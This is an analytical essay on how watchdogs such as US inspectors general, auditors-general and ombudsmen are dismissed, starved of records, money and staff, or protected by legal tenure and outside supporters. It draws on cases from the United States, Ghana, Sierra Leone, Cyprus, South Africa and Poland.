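*From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms 2026), an August 2026 investigation for the news site NOTUS, compared the output of the cabinet departments' IGs in the first half of the fiscal year, from October 2025 to March 2026, with the same months of 2020 to 2024. On average, the IGs issued 15 percent fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports.

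That is a large drop, and comparing the same months avoids one obvious mistake, since IGs publish more at some times of year than others. But there are several explanations besides timid or partisan leadership:

- The offices are smaller. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* puts the average cabinet IG's staff at more than 19 percent below its level in December 2024, which could account for most of the fall without any change in anyone's courage.
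- Congress let funding lapse during the same months. FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office* reports that this limited the work of the Homeland Security IG, who had failed to post two semiannual reports in a row.
- The baseline years were unusual, because the pandemic programmes gave IGs an enormous amount of fraud to find.
- Some IGs say they now try to prevent fraud rather than report on it afterwards. Government Executive quoted one acting IG in July 2026 as calling this "the best time to be in the inspector general community".

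Some of the decline would probably have happened without the dismissals. Trump appointed the Homeland Security IG, Joseph Cuffari, in his first term and did not dismiss him in 2025, yet Cuffari's office struggled too.

Counting reports also doesn't measure how critical they are. An IG could publish as many as before but leave out anything that might annoy the secretary. It would be more informative to count the reports that criticised decisions by the department's current leaders, and to check whether that number fell further where Trump had replaced the IG than where he had not.

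### Ghana: an auditor goes on leave

American IGs have weak protection by international standards. Many constitutions protect the state auditor as strongly as a senior judge, and three recent cases show how that protection works when an auditor has made powerful enemies.

Under Ghana's constitution, the president can remove the auditor-general only through the procedure used for senior judges, which requires proof of misconduct or incapacity. Daniel Domelevo, the auditor-general in 2020, was in a dispute with a senior minister over about $1 million that the government had paid the consulting firm Kroll. Domelevo said he could find no evidence that Kroll had done the work.

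At the end of June 2020, President Nana Akufo-Addo told Domelevo to take 123 days of leave he had supposedly accumulated, rather than trying to prove misconduct. When Domelevo protested, the president raised the number to 167. A deputy ran the office in the meantime. When Domelevo came back in March 2021, the board of the audit service claimed that its records showed he had already passed the retirement age of 60. He disputed the date of birth in those records, but the president retired him anyway.

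Civil society groups had challenged the forced leave in the Supreme Court, which ruled in May 2023 that it was unconstitutional. The ruling may discourage future presidents from forcing an auditor to take leave, but it came almost three years after the order and more than two years after Domelevo had lost the job.

### Sierra Leone: three years' suspension

Sierra Leone's government followed the procedure for removing a judge when it removed the auditor-general, Lara Taylor-Pearce. President Julius Maada Bio suspended her and her deputy in November 2021, a few weeks before her annual audit report was due. A tribunal then examined whether she had committed professional misconduct, which she denied. It recommended her removal in 2024, and parliament voted for it that December.

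She had strong formal protection against dismissal, because the president could not dismiss her alone, she had a hearing, and parliament made the final decision. But the president could suspend her alone, and this kept her out of office throughout the process. Somebody else was signing the audits when Sierra Leone held its June 2023 presidential election, which Bio won. Even if the tribunal had cleared her completely, she would still have lost those years in office.

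A slow and careful procedure is supposed to help the accused. If the accused is suspended throughout, it helps whoever wanted her gone.

### Cyprus: the court says yes

In Cyprus neither the president nor parliament can dismiss the auditor-general, who has the same protection as a judge of the highest court. Odysseas Michaelides took the job in 2014 and became popular for his attacks on waste and corruption, many of them public and strongly worded. In 2024 the attorney-general, George Savvides, with whom he had been feuding, asked the Supreme Constitutional Court to remove him for inappropriate conduct. The judges unanimously removed him a few months later, on 18 September 2024, and he left office immediately.

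Michaelides' supporters think the establishment removed him because he had embarrassed it. The judges thought his behaviour towards other officials, including his public accusations against them, was incompatible with the office. These views can be compatible, since an auditor can be right about corruption and still treat people unfairly. A rule that allows removal for misconduct must sometimes be applied.

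This procedure was better than in the other cases because a body that did not report to the president heard both sides and could have refused. Its weakness was that the attorney-general, who could start the case, was one of the people Michaelides had criticised. No higher court in Cyprus could correct a mistake, either. Michaelides could turn to the European Court of Human Rights, but it takes years and very rarely orders a state to reinstate anyone.

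### Who runs the office in the meantime?

Of the four countries, only Cyprus kept its watchdog in office until a court had decided whether he should go. In Ghana, Sierra Leone and the United States, the watchdogs stopped working long before any ruling. Akufo-Addo sidelined Domelevo within a few days, and the ruling in Domelevo's case took almost three years. Trump removed the American IGs in one evening. Eight months later, a judge ruled that their removal was unlawful but did not reinstate them.

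Losing the office immediately is a particular problem under notice rules because notice is the only protection they offer. That protection depends on legislators who care enough to use the 30 days. If the president's party controls Congress and does not want a fight, following the rule merely delays a dismissal by a month, and breaking it has almost no consequences for the president. Congress could change that by providing that a dismissal without notice has no effect and that the IG keeps access to the building and files until the 30 days end. The president could still remove any IG he wanted, so courts would have to accept a smaller limit on his power than under a for-cause rule. It is doubtful that the present Supreme Court would accept even that.

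A judge can do more for people who may be dismissed only for cause. Reyes could do little for people whom Trump was entitled to dismiss a month later. CBS News reports that Judge Jesse Furman retroactively reinstated the prosecutor Maurene Comey, but by then she had been out of her job for 15 months. The administration also argues that Congress may not restrict the president's removal power in this way, and in March 2026 the board that hears federal employees' appeals agreed. A law professor quoted by CBS News predicts that the Supreme Court will have to decide.

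Giving the power of removal to someone other than the person under examination seems to help most. Trump could not dismiss Gene Dodaro, who served out his term at the Government Accountability Office in 2025 despite repeatedly finding that the administration was unlawfully withholding money. The Postal Service's IG, whom only the postal governors can remove, was still in office in September 2025 and running the IGs' council. Both cases involve the same president and year as the January dismissals, so they are a better comparison than Ghana or Cyprus. But nobody knows whether Trump would have dismissed either of them if he could have, and he may not have cared about the Postal Service.

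The dispute is hard to settle mainly because outsiders can't see when a legal protection works. A leader may think about dismissing a watchdog, hear from a lawyer what it would involve, and drop the idea without anyone outside finding out. The record therefore consists of the times when deterrence failed. In the 44 quiet years after 1981, the law may have deterred many dismissals, or few presidents may have badly wanted an IG gone.

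White House papers and memoirs could eventually show which dismissals presidents considered and why they gave them up. Until then, researchers could compare IGs whom a given president can dismiss with watchdogs whom he cannot, and check whether the second group publishes more findings against his appointees. They would have to account for differences between the offices, since Congress has tended to give the strongest protection to IGs at bodies like the Postal Service, where presidents have less to fear.

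## Can a watchdog be disabled without being fired?

An agency can keep a sitting inspector general (IG) from finding anything by refusing records or supplying them too late to be useful. The White House can withhold money or leave the post empty, and officials can restrict who reads a finished report. A president who dismisses an IG is supposed to warn Congress 30 days ahead, but most of these other methods require no warning, so outsiders may learn of them only if the watchdog complains.

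### The FBI reads the files first

Until 2010 the Justice Department's IG normally received grand jury testimony, wiretap information and credit reports when he asked for them. That year the FBI's lawyers decided that the laws protecting this material applied to the IG too, and they began to check documents before handing them over. The IG got the records for several major reviews only after the Attorney General or the deputy gave permission, so he depended on the goodwill of the people who ran the department he was examining.

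An agency can do as much damage by checking every page before it releases documents as by refusing to release them. An auditor who waits a year for documents may finish after the responsible official has left, and the agency can truthfully say that it never refused anything.

In August 2014, 47 IGs complained to Congress about limits on access at the Justice Department, the Peace Corps and the Environmental Protection Agency. In a legal opinion of July 2015, the Justice Department largely sided with the FBI. It concluded that the IG could see the protected material for many investigations but not all, because Congress had not clearly exempted IGs from the secrecy laws. Congress added that exemption in the Inspector General Empowerment Act of December 2016. The problem took six years to fix, although Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's IG, had repeatedly testified to Congress about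 it.

### GAO sues the vice president

GAO can sue for records, but it lost the one big case it brought. In 2001 a task force under Vice President Dick Cheney drew up a national energy policy, and two Democratic congressmen asked GAO to find out whom the task force had met. GAO asked for names, dates, subjects and costs, and dropped an earlier request for minutes. Cheney argued that GAO had no authority to ask and that presidents need candid advice.

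David Walker, the Comptroller General, sued in February 2002. Judge John Bates dismissed the case, *Walker v. Cheney*, that December without deciding whether GAO was entitled to the records. He ruled that Walker lacked *standing*, which requires a person who sues to have suffered a concrete injury. Walker had lost nothing personally. Any injury belonged to Congress, and neither house nor any committee had authorised the suit or issued a subpoena. Walker did not appeal.

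A 2017 law says GAO may sue for agency records and requires courts to recognise that authority. This answers part of Bates's objection, but a judge could still decide that an official of Congress has suffered no injury of his own.

Intelligence agencies resisted GAO for decades, arguing that the congressional intelligence committees already oversaw them. In 2010 Congress made the director of national intelligence write rules for GAO's access. Senator Chuck Grassley described a newer refusal in March 2026, saying GAO could not obtain a classified report on undercover tests of airport checkpoints or talk to Transportation Security Administration (TSA) staff, according to CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report*.

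### Eleven refusals at Homeland Security

The report that GAO wanted came from Joseph Cuffari, IG of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), who was also having trouble getting records. On 2 March 2026 he wrote to six committee leaders that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office. Cuffari's letter, which Peters (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, attached to one of his own, lists 11 refusals. They involve eight databases at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), Customs and Border Protection (CBP), TSA, the department's intelligence office and its security staff.

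| Database | What it covers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement Integrated Database | Immigration enforcement | ICE ended about ten years of access in November 2025, at CBP's request |
| BorderStat | Border crossings and inspections | CBP refused direct access |
| CI2MS | Counterintelligence cases | The intelligence office refused access for a criminal investigation and for an audit |
| TECS | Border screening and admissions | CBP refused access |
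| Integrated Security Management System | Staff and contractors eligible to see secrets | DHS ended investigators' standing access in September 2025 |
| Secure Flight | Screening of airline passengers | TSA supplied extracts but refused direct access |
| Unified Immigration Portal | Arrests, detentions and releases | CBP offered only predefined extracts |
| Integrated Decision Support | ICE data for analysis | ICE refused access |

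The other two refusals concerned secret intelligence programmes run by agencies outside the department. Those agencies had approved access for Cuffari's office, but the department's intelligence office would not give the formal briefing required for access. One of the programmes held information for Cuffari's review of how the Secret Service handles threats, which he opened after a gunman tried to kill Trump in July 2024.

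The criminal investigation in the table had national security implications. The department proposed conditions for access that would have revealed details of the case to people who, Cuffari wrote, might be connected to the allegations. It had also promised access in July 2025 if the director of national intelligence agreed. She agreed in September, but the department still refused.

Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, denied blocking anyone. Two days after the letter, she told Congress that Cuffari could have access to anything but had to narrow his requests by detailing what he needed. She accused him of wanting "unfettered access to every single thing in the department". Her general counsel, James Percival, had already asked him to justify requests under "six distinct variables" and raised the prospect of fishing expeditions. Cuffari replied that he had never asked for continuous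 access to every system, and that his office starts each audit with written notice of its subject, scope and objective.

Noem had a reasonable point about databases, because the law gives IGs timely access to all records but doesn't clearly entitle them to a permanent login. But it allows only two grounds for refusing the records themselves. The department used neither and, rather than refuse openly, chose a way that required no explanation. Percival named no statute that expressly limits IGs' access, and Cuffari had never received the written reasons that a secretary must give for halting a review on national security grounds.

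The department did, however, remind Cuffari of the secretary's power to halt reviews. Duckworth, a Democratic senator, complained in February 2026 that Percival had pointed out this power to Cuffari's staff, and Government Executive (2026) quoted a department official stressing that the secretary may pause some inquiries. Noem also asked for a list of every open case, including criminal ones, so that she could consider which to end. Greenblatt (2026), in *Statement on DHS Inspector General Threats*, called the threats "a shot across the bow". Cuffari's office had just announced a review of immigration enforcement.

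Trump fired Noem within days of the letter, though she faced several other controversies and Cuffari's complaint may have had little to do with it. Her successor, Markwayne Mullin, encouraged staff to cooperate with the IG, according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie Kristi Noem’s Humiliation Sealed in Sweeping DHS Purge*. By April Cuffari was investigating how Noem and her adviser Corey Lewandowski had awarded contracts, ABC News (2026) reported. In June Mullin said he was letting existing contracts run until the IG had reviewed them (Bloomberg Government, *DHS Chief Mullin Says He Canceled Most Contracts Left by Noem*, 2026).

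In August the office published an audit of relief workers who had skipped homes with Trump signs after a hurricane. The office found that a policy from Noem's time had hampered the inquiry, according to *DHS watchdog says Noem-era policy hampered probe into FEMA employees skipping homes* (Newhouse, 2026). So the office was working again, at least in part. Neither side seems to have said publicly whether the IG's staff can now log in to all eight databases.

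### Restricting a finished report

Cuffari's classified report on the airport tests raised serious concerns about letting passengers keep their shoes on, a popular change the department had announced in July 2025. CBS News reports that the department had 90 days to submit a plan to correct the faults, and that the deadline appeared to have passed. Grassley said he had heard that a department memo barred Cuffari from discussing the report with certain committees. Percival also warned Cuffari that telling Congress about his access problems could be "bad faith and bordering on a material misrepresentation".

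Restricting a report keeps a watchdog's finished work from its audience. The public may not know that the report exists, and a legislator who has read it may not be free to say what is wrong. An IG's own office can also withhold findings, and Katz and Alms cite cancelled reports and deleted web pages among the signs of weaker oversight.

Leaks sometimes make secret findings public. In November 2026 the New York Times obtained a draft report by Cuffari's office on the rushed training of ICE officers. *Trump admin's hiring blitz exposed as 'catastrophic failure' in leaked report* (Lynch, 2026) summarises the draft. More than 3,500 recruits with police experience could do their basic training online, some in less than a day, and one recruit took an entry test 32 times before passing. The draft was unfinished, so its absence from the office's website doesn't show that anyone suppressed it.

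### Withholding money Congress has approved

Before a federal body can spend its money, the White House budget office (OMB) must *apportion* it, or release it into the body's account. Lieberman (2026), in *White House Blocks $2 Billion for Education*, describes this step as typically routine and says earlier administrations nearly always completed it within about six weeks of the budget becoming law.

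On 26 September 2025 OMB told the IGs' council, CIGIE, that it would release no money for the year starting in October. CIGIE had planned to spend $22.5 million, with only $1.85 million coming from new appropriations and the rest from member offices and training fees, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*. The block therefore also held up money that IGs had contributed from their own budgets.

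OMB called this a "policy decision". In October the White House said that IGs had "become corrupt, partisan and in some cases, have lied to the public". The government shutdown that began on 1 October did not cause it, because CIGIE's fund does not expire at the end of each year.

The funding block interrupted training and the work of the committee that handles complaints against IGs. It also took down Oversight.gov, which holds more than 34,000 IG reports and hosts the websites of 28 offices. At least 15 sites with whistleblower hotlines went offline, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025). In a letter to OMB, the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) complained that the National Science Foundation's IG was among those who lost a site for whistleblowers. Many offices put up temporary pages, but an employee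 trying to report fraud that month might still have found a dead link and given up, and reports lost this way can't be counted.

Collins and Grassley (2025), two senior Republican senators, asked OMB who had made the decision, on what legal authority, and why the office couldn't review CIGIE while the council stayed open. OMB soon released $5 million for CIGIE's pandemic fraud committee, and on 18 November it released nearly $4.3 million for CIGIE itself, to last until 30 January.

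That was a partial retreat. OpenOMB's *Inspectors General Council Fund*, a public record of these releases, shows that CIGIE had about $27.6 million available at the time. A later entry shows another $3.1 million for the second quarter and $22.1 million assigned to the following financial year. On those figures, OMB had released about a quarter of the money and postponed the rest. CIGIE could keep its websites running but could hardly plan a year's training.

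Then, in September 2026, a House committee approved a bill to abolish the council. American Oversight objects in *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026) that the bill would let the White House oversee IGs. The bill lapses unless both houses pass it before the new Congress meets in January.

The bill's supporters rely on GAO's criticism of how CIGIE handles complaints (Newhouse 2026, *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*). Besides the missed deadlines, GAO found that some final reports misstated the investigators' conclusions (House Oversight Committee, *Comer, Sessions, Higgins, Biggs Continue Oversight of CIGIE Following GAO Report*). These faults are serious, and Congress could reasonably give the job to somebody else. But the White House is a poor choice because IGs examine the president's own appointees.

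### Vacancies and lost staff

The State Department had no confirmed IG from early 2008 until September 2013, which covered Hillary Clinton's whole time as secretary. A retired ambassador and career diplomat ran the office. The audits continued, but he was examining his former colleagues without the backing of Senate confirmation if he upset them.

A vacancy is visible but easy to ignore, because no single event prompts a protest. CBPP (2025), a think tank, found in November 2025 that Trump had left most of the inspector general posts he emptied in January vacant for over eight months. An American IG's office still keeps its legal powers under an acting head, unlike Taiwan's Control Yuan when its seats are empty.

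Staff losses are slower and less noticeable. Federal IG offices have lost nearly 1,500 people since 2024, according to FedScoop. Garcia (2025), the senior Democrat on the House oversight committee, collected figures from the offices. The Education Department's IG had lost 20 percent of its staff since late 2023 and had its fewest auditors in decades, and the Treasury's IG expected to have 31 percent fewer people than in 2024. Much of this came from government-wide offers to resign or retire early, so it wasn't necessarily an attack on IGs, but losing its most experienced auditors weakens an office whatever the motive.

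The 2027 budget proposal is more deliberate. It would cut 85 posts and nearly $22 million from Cuffari's office while the department's budget grows by 5.7 percent, and it would end contracts for work such as digital forensics. According to the budget documents, the loss of staff "will impact the OIG's capacity to perform oversight". Taiwan's legislature also cut the Control Yuan's operating budget in 2025 without removing any of its members.

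An agency can also weaken a watchdog by placing its own person in the watchdog's office. In May 2025 CIGIE told Congress that the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had placed a senior adviser in the office of the intelligence IG. He attended the IG's meetings but reported to Gabbard. Garcia writes that Gabbard's office put the IG office's acting general counsel on leave while she was trying to resolve the problem. Even if the agency withholds no documents, staff will be careful about what they say in front of a colleague they know works for the director.

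### When does an agency have a good reason to refuse?

Some limits on a watchdog's access to records and witnesses are sensible. A wiretap transcript can expose an informant, and interviewing a witness too early can warn a suspect or give a defence lawyer conflicting statements to use at trial. Databases such as TECS and Secure Flight hold records of millions of travellers who have done nothing wrong, and every extra login is another way for someone to misuse or steal those records.

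Agencies can deal with most of these risks without refusing the IG access. IG staff can hold security clearances, and an IG can put secrets in a classified annex and publish the rest. Prosecutors can ask the IG to delay a particular interview until after a trial. The IG could have read-only access to databases that record every search, and someone outside the department could check the log.

Extracts protect privacy better, but the audited agency prepares them. Cuffari's auditors could not check whether TSA's extracts were complete. As a compromise, the auditors could write the query and watch the agency run it.

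Secrecy is a weak explanation for some of the refusals at Homeland Security, because the agencies that owned the secrets had approved access. It also seems to have had little to do with the Education Department's conduct in 2025. According to Garcia, the department cancelled all of the IG's scheduled interviews about its staff cuts and insisted that its lawyers attend any new ones. Employees are unlikely to criticise the secretary with those lawyers present.

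### Does access matter more than tenure?

For ordinary work, access to records probably matters more than protection from dismissal. Walker had a 15-year term and the president could not dismiss him, but he never got Cheney's records. Cuffari's office used the ICE database for about ten years, although a president could have removed the inspector general at any time with a letter and a month's notice. Funding comes next, because an office can survive one quarter of poor funding but not the steady loss of staff who know how to read the files.

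Tenure matters most when a watchdog has to complain. Trump named a replacement for René Rocque, the Education Department's acting IG, within two weeks of her complaint to Congress. An IG who expects the same may accept the extracts and say nothing, and then nobody outside the agency learns that it refused anything. Cuffari first asked for the counterintelligence database in April 2025 and sent his letter listing the refusals eleven months later.

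Better records would help settle the question. A spending law once required Cuffari to report refusals to Congress every quarter, but he noted that the requirement had technically lapsed. If Congress required every IG to publish the dates of each request and answer, and the reason for any refusal, researchers could compare agencies and see delays as well as denials. They would also need to know how many auditors each office had, how much money it asked for, and how much OMB released and when.

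The ICE database offers a more direct test. Researchers could count the audits that relied on it between 2019, when Cuffari became IG, and November 2025, and compare that with the number of similar audits the office completed afterwards. They could then do the same for the office's audits that never used the database. Because the same IG was in charge before and after the loss of access, a larger fall in the first group would suggest that the cause was lost access rather than a change of IG. To measure the effect of tenure, they would need an office that got a new IG but kept its staff, money and access to databases.

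## Do reputation and outside supporters protect a watchdog?

A watchdog that complains about missing records or money needs someone else to act on the complaint. Its *outside constituency* consists of groups beyond the body it watches that value the watchdog's work and will defend it even at some loss to themselves. That willingness matters because many people will praise an auditor when they have nothing to lose.

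### How a forester beat the Speaker of the House

The main theory here comes from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who studied how some American agencies came to do things that powerful politicians opposed. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter 2001) describes how Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester at the Agriculture Department, won control of the national forest reserves from the Interior Department in 1905. Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House, had called Pinchot's bureau a "cheat and a fraud". Pinchot publicised the bureau's work and recruited women's clubs, the Sierra Club, ranchers' organisations and the National Board of Trade. These groups had little else in common. By 1905 even some legislators who had applauded Cannon's attack two years earlier supported the transfer.

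Carpenter argues that an agency can act against politicians' wishes if it offers something they can't easily get elsewhere and its supporters come from many different groups. The Interior Department lacked such varied support. It managed vast public lands and paid out Civil War pensions, but on pensions it had to do what congressional Republicans and one veterans' organisation wanted.

The successful agencies Carpenter studied delivered the mail and policed the food supply, so people would have noticed if they stopped. Watchdogs lack that advantage because hardly anyone notices when an audit is never written.

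Busuioc and Lodge (2016) argue in *The Reputational Basis of Public Accountability* that officials who answer for their conduct, and the bodies that question them, both care mainly about looking competent to the audiences they depend on. Ombudsmen and auditors should therefore be diligent, because their reputations depend on oversight alone. Legislators can impress voters in many other ways, and tend to ignore an agency until there is a scandal. If this is right, legislators are likely to be unreliable defenders of a watchdog, because oversight is a minor part of their work.

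### What a ruler compares

The theory implies that a ruler attacks a watchdog if the harm its supporters can do to him in response is smaller than the damage he avoids by attacking. He avoids only part of the damage its reports would do, because findings leak and staff talk even after an attack.

The numbers in this table are invented units of political damage.

| What the ruler does | Damage from reports | Price imposed by supporters | Total |
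|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the watchdog alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Dismisses it, and strong supporters react | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Cuts its budget, and the same supporters barely notice | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Dismisses it, and weak supporters react | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If a watchdog has strong supporters, the ruler is worse off dismissing it than leaving it alone. But the supporters don't make the watchdog safe, because the ruler does better still by cutting its budget.

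Even powerful supporters can offer a watchdog little protection if they are unlikely to act. If some senators could do 20 units of damage by blocking the ruler's nominees, but there is only a 10 percent chance that they will, the expected damage is 2 units. Bad press adds 1 unit, for the total of 3 in the bottom row.

How much political support a ruler loses by acting against a watchdog also depends on who the watchdog's supporters are. A group that already opposes the ruler has little support left to withdraw, so ten hostile organisations may worry him less than one coalition partner. This is probably the best reason for a watchdog to want many kinds of supporters, since some are likely to be people the ruler needs.

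Real rulers don't calculate this way, and some attack in anger. But the comparison leads to a testable prediction that a watchdog should be safer when its supporters control something the ruler wants.

### Thuli Madonsela and the president's swimming pool

South Africa's ombudsman, the Public Protector, has strong legal protection. Only a two-thirds vote of the National Assembly can remove her, and only for misconduct, incompetence or incapacity.

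In March 2014 Thuli Madonsela, then South Africa's Public Protector, reported on security upgrades at Nkandla, President Jacob Zuma's private home. The project's estimated cost was 246 million rand. It included a visitors' centre, an amphitheatre, a cattle kraal, a chicken run and a swimming pool, none of which had anything to do with security. Madonsela told Zuma to repay a reasonable share of the cost of these features and to reprimand the ministers involved.

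Zuma's party, the African National Congress (ANC), took his side. A deputy minister accused Madonsela of working for the CIA. The police minister decided that the pool was a water supply for fighting fires, and the Assembly resolved that Zuma owed nothing. But the ANC never moved to dismiss her. After the 2014 election it held 249 of the 400 seats, 18 short of the two-thirds needed to remove her, and opposition parties had no reason to vote with it.

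Two of those parties then took the president and the Assembly to court. The Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF) want to nationalise land and the Democratic Alliance (DA) favours free markets, so they formed a small version of the mixed coalition Carpenter describes. Eight days before the hearing, Zuma circulated a draft order under which he would pay after all. The Constitutional Court still ruled on the case, unanimously, on 31 March 2016. Chief Justice Mogoeng (2016), in *Economic Freedom Fighters v Speaker of the National Assembly and Others*, held that the Public Protector's remedies are binding. He reasoned that very few culprits would let a remedy have any effect if compliance were optional. The Treasury later set Zuma's bill at about 7.8 million rand, and he paid it.

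Madonsela's supporters had withheld the votes needed to remove her and risked the expense of a lawsuit to enforce her findings. Some scholars think the court went too far. *The powers of the South African public protector*, a note on the case, argues that the judges ignored the text and history of the constitution. The ruling gave the next Public Protector far more power than most ombudsmen have.

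### The same office under Busisiwe Mkhwebane

Madonsela's term ended that October, and Busisiwe Mkhwebane succeeded her. The DA was the only party to oppose the appointment, according to its chief whip, Gwarube (2023), in *Unfit Public Protector Mkhwebane’s removal a victory for Parliament and accountability*.

In 2017 Mkhwebane ordered parliament to begin changing the central bank's constitutional mandate. The courts overturned that order and several of her other reports. In 2019 the Constitutional Court upheld a ruling that she must personally pay 15 percent of the central bank's legal costs.

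The DA proposed her removal that December. A panel of three lawyers found in 2021 that she had a case to answer. Its chair, Bess Nkabinde, had been one of the judges who ruled in favour of Madonsela's powers. A committee with members from every party then heard 24 witnesses, and on 11 September 2023 the Assembly voted 318 to 43 to remove her, according to Parliament of South Africa (2023). BusinessLIVE's *Another grim milestone for Busisiwe Mkhwebane as National Assembly fires her* (2023) reports that she was the first head of a South African constitutional watchdog to lose office this way since the end of apartheid.

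All the ANC's members voted with the DA to remove Mkhwebane as Public Protector, while every EFF member present voted against, according to the Cape Times' *MPs vote to remove Mkhwebane as Public Protector*. Mkhwebane had about five weeks of her term left, but the vote cost her a good deal of money. SABC News' *Mkhwebane impeached through Parliament vote, loses pension* reports that Madonsela had left with a gratuity of around 7.5 million rand.

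Mkhwebane's investigation of a theft at President Cyril Ramaphosa's Phala Phala game farm can't explain why the process to remove her began. The DA had filed its motion two and a half years earlier, and the panel had reported before the farm became a scandal. But the timing of her suspension does look bad. Shiko notes in *MPs vote to remove Mkhwebane from office* that Ramaphosa suspended her in 2022, shortly after she began the investigation. A High Court bench thought the suspension was tainted by bias, though the Constitutional Court later upheld it.

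A two-thirds rule protects a watchdog only while more than a third of the legislature is unwilling to remove it. Madonsela and Mkhwebane were subject to the same removal law. The ANC could not find the 18 more votes it needed to remove Madonsela, but the law did not protect Mkhwebane because the two largest parties both wanted her gone.

Mkhwebane's removal fits the theory that reputation protects a watchdog, but it doesn't show that she was removed because she had lost hers. The court defeats that ruined her reputation were also evidence of incompetence, which is a legal ground for removal, so legislators could have voted to remove her without considering her reputation.

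### Adam Bodnar outstays his term

Poland's case is clearer, because hardly anyone accused the ombudsman of incompetence. Dozens of civil society groups proposed Adam Bodnar for the post, and parliament elected him to a five-year term in 2015. A few months later the Law and Justice party (PiS) came to power. Bodnar criticised its changes to the courts and defended people it disliked, including migrants and gay people.

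Parliament gave his office less money for 2016 than it had received the year before. PiS could not easily dismiss him, because that required three-fifths of the votes in the Sejm, the lower house, and the party had only slightly more than half. This fits the pattern in the table, where a ruler who finds dismissal too difficult cuts the budget instead, though here the legal rule was a large part of the difficulty.

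Bodnar's term ended in September 2020. By law he stayed until a successor took over, and the Sejm and the Senate had to agree on one. More than a thousand organisations supported Zuzanna Rudzińska-Bluszcz, a lawyer from his office, but the Sejm refused to elect her. It chose a deputy foreign minister, then a PiS legislator, then a senator whom PiS supported. The Senate, where the opposition had a tiny majority, rejected all three.

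PiS legislators had meanwhile gone to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in April 2021 that an ombudsman could not stay on after the five years set by the constitution. That is a reasonable reading of the text, but many lawyers did not regard the Tribunal as independent, because PiS had filled it with its own choices, including some for seats that the previous parliament had already lawfully filled. The Tribunal gave parliament three months to write a new rule. Parliament didn't, and Bodnar left in July. About a week later Marcin Wiącek, a law professor acceptable to both sides, took office.

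Bodnar's supporters kept him in office for ten extra months and prevented a partisan from succeeding him. The candidate backed by a thousand organisations was not elected, but a bare majority of senators blocked three of the government's candidates.

### Why letters did not bring the inspectors general back

American inspectors general (IGs) had admirers in both parties when President Trump dismissed 17 of them in January 2025. Public Domain's *Profiles of the Purge* interviews one of the 17, Mark Greenblatt of the Interior Department. His office reported that Ryan Zinke, an interior secretary under Trump, had misused his position and lied to investigators. It also found that Tommy Beaudreau, Biden's deputy secretary, had improperly held oil company stocks. It cleared officials from both administrations of other charges.

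An IG should have a record like that, but it doesn't give either party a strong reason to defend him. The people he exposed may resent him. Zinke called IG investigations "political hit jobs". David Bernhardt, who succeeded Zinke, wrote that such inquiries were often "weaponized" against political appointees, although Greenblatt's office had not substantiated a lobbying complaint against Bernhardt.

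Senators asked Trump for the notice and reasons he owed them, and then the Senate confirmed his replacements. Senators had stronger tools, such as blocking nominees. In 2020 Chuck Grassley, a Republican who has championed IGs for decades, blocked two of Trump's nominees until the White House explained why it had dismissed the IGs for intelligence and the State Department. He got an explanation, but neither man got his job back. Grassley blocked nominees again in August 2025, this time to protect tax credits for wind power, a big industry in his state of Iowa. Iowans are much more likely to know what they lose if a wind farm closes than what they lose when the Agriculture Department loses its IG.

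Republican senators also had a lot to lose by penalising Trump, who can support a challenger in a senator's next primary. Thom Tillis, who has delayed Trump's nominee to lead the Government Accountability Office (GAO), is retiring and doesn't face that risk. Busuioc and Lodge point out that punishing someone can embarrass the punisher, and a Republican Senate that penalised Trump would have been telling voters that its own party's president had broken the law.

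Dismissing all seventeen officials at once probably also reduced the political damage to Trump. Separate dismissals would have produced seventeen news stories, each about an investigation that somebody cared about, instead of one story about a kind of official most voters could not name. Most of the advocacy groups that protested loudest already opposed him.

It was also a lot to ask senators to risk their careers to keep the IGs for 30 more days, which was all the notice the law guaranteed.

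Congressional support seems to have achieved more in the dispute over the IGs' council. The White House had refused to release the council's money, but it released part of the money after Grassley and Susan Collins questioned the refusal. Collins has leverage over the White House because she chairs the Senate committee that writes spending bills. Whistleblower hotlines had also stopped working, which was bad publicity, and it is hard to know whether that or the senators' pressure mattered more.

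### What supporters may want in return

A watchdog that needs supporters has a reason to choose cases they will like. Waste in a famous building project, for example, makes a better headline than beatings in a psychiatric ward. Busuioc and Lodge cite a study of safety inspectors who wanted to look in control, so they concentrated on incidents that outsiders could notice and neglected others at the same sites.

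Not every watchdog gives in to this. In 2019 Bodnar's office questioned how Polish police had treated a man suspected of murdering a ten-year-old girl, after officers led him away barefoot and in handcuffs. Tabloids and politicians were furious, and Bodnar can hardly have expected to gain supporters. He could risk angering people because his term was fixed, whereas an office with weaker legal protection might have kept quiet.

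Supporters can also be partisan. The EFF sued to enforce Madonsela's findings against one president, then voted to keep Mkhwebane, who had been investigating another. Weeks after her removal, Mkhwebane entered parliament as an EFF member. The simplest explanation is that the party supports whoever is investigating the president. Bodnar became justice minister in December 2023, in the coalition that replaced PiS. Anyone can still check his earlier findings against the law and the facts, but his appointment makes it easier for the next government to dismiss an ombudsman's criticism as politics.

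Bertelli and Busuioc (2020), in *Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power*, raise the broader worry that politicians will be afraid to supervise an agency with a good reputation, even an undeserved one. The groups that admire an agency may also be quite unlike the voters, who never chose them. Bertelli and Busuioc are writing about agencies that make policy. The danger is smaller with a watchdog that can only make recommendations, and much larger with one whose orders are binding, like South Africa's Public Protector since 2016. The country's courts could correct Mkhwebane, but removing her took almost four years.

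### Does reputation come before survival?

Madonsela became famous mostly because of the Nkandla investigation. If Zuma had been able to dismiss her in 2013, few people outside South Africa would know her name. Staying in office can therefore build a watchdog's reputation. Even a watchdog that threatens no one can become known for calm professionalism if it lasts long enough. A list of respected watchdogs that lasted is therefore poor evidence that respect protected them.

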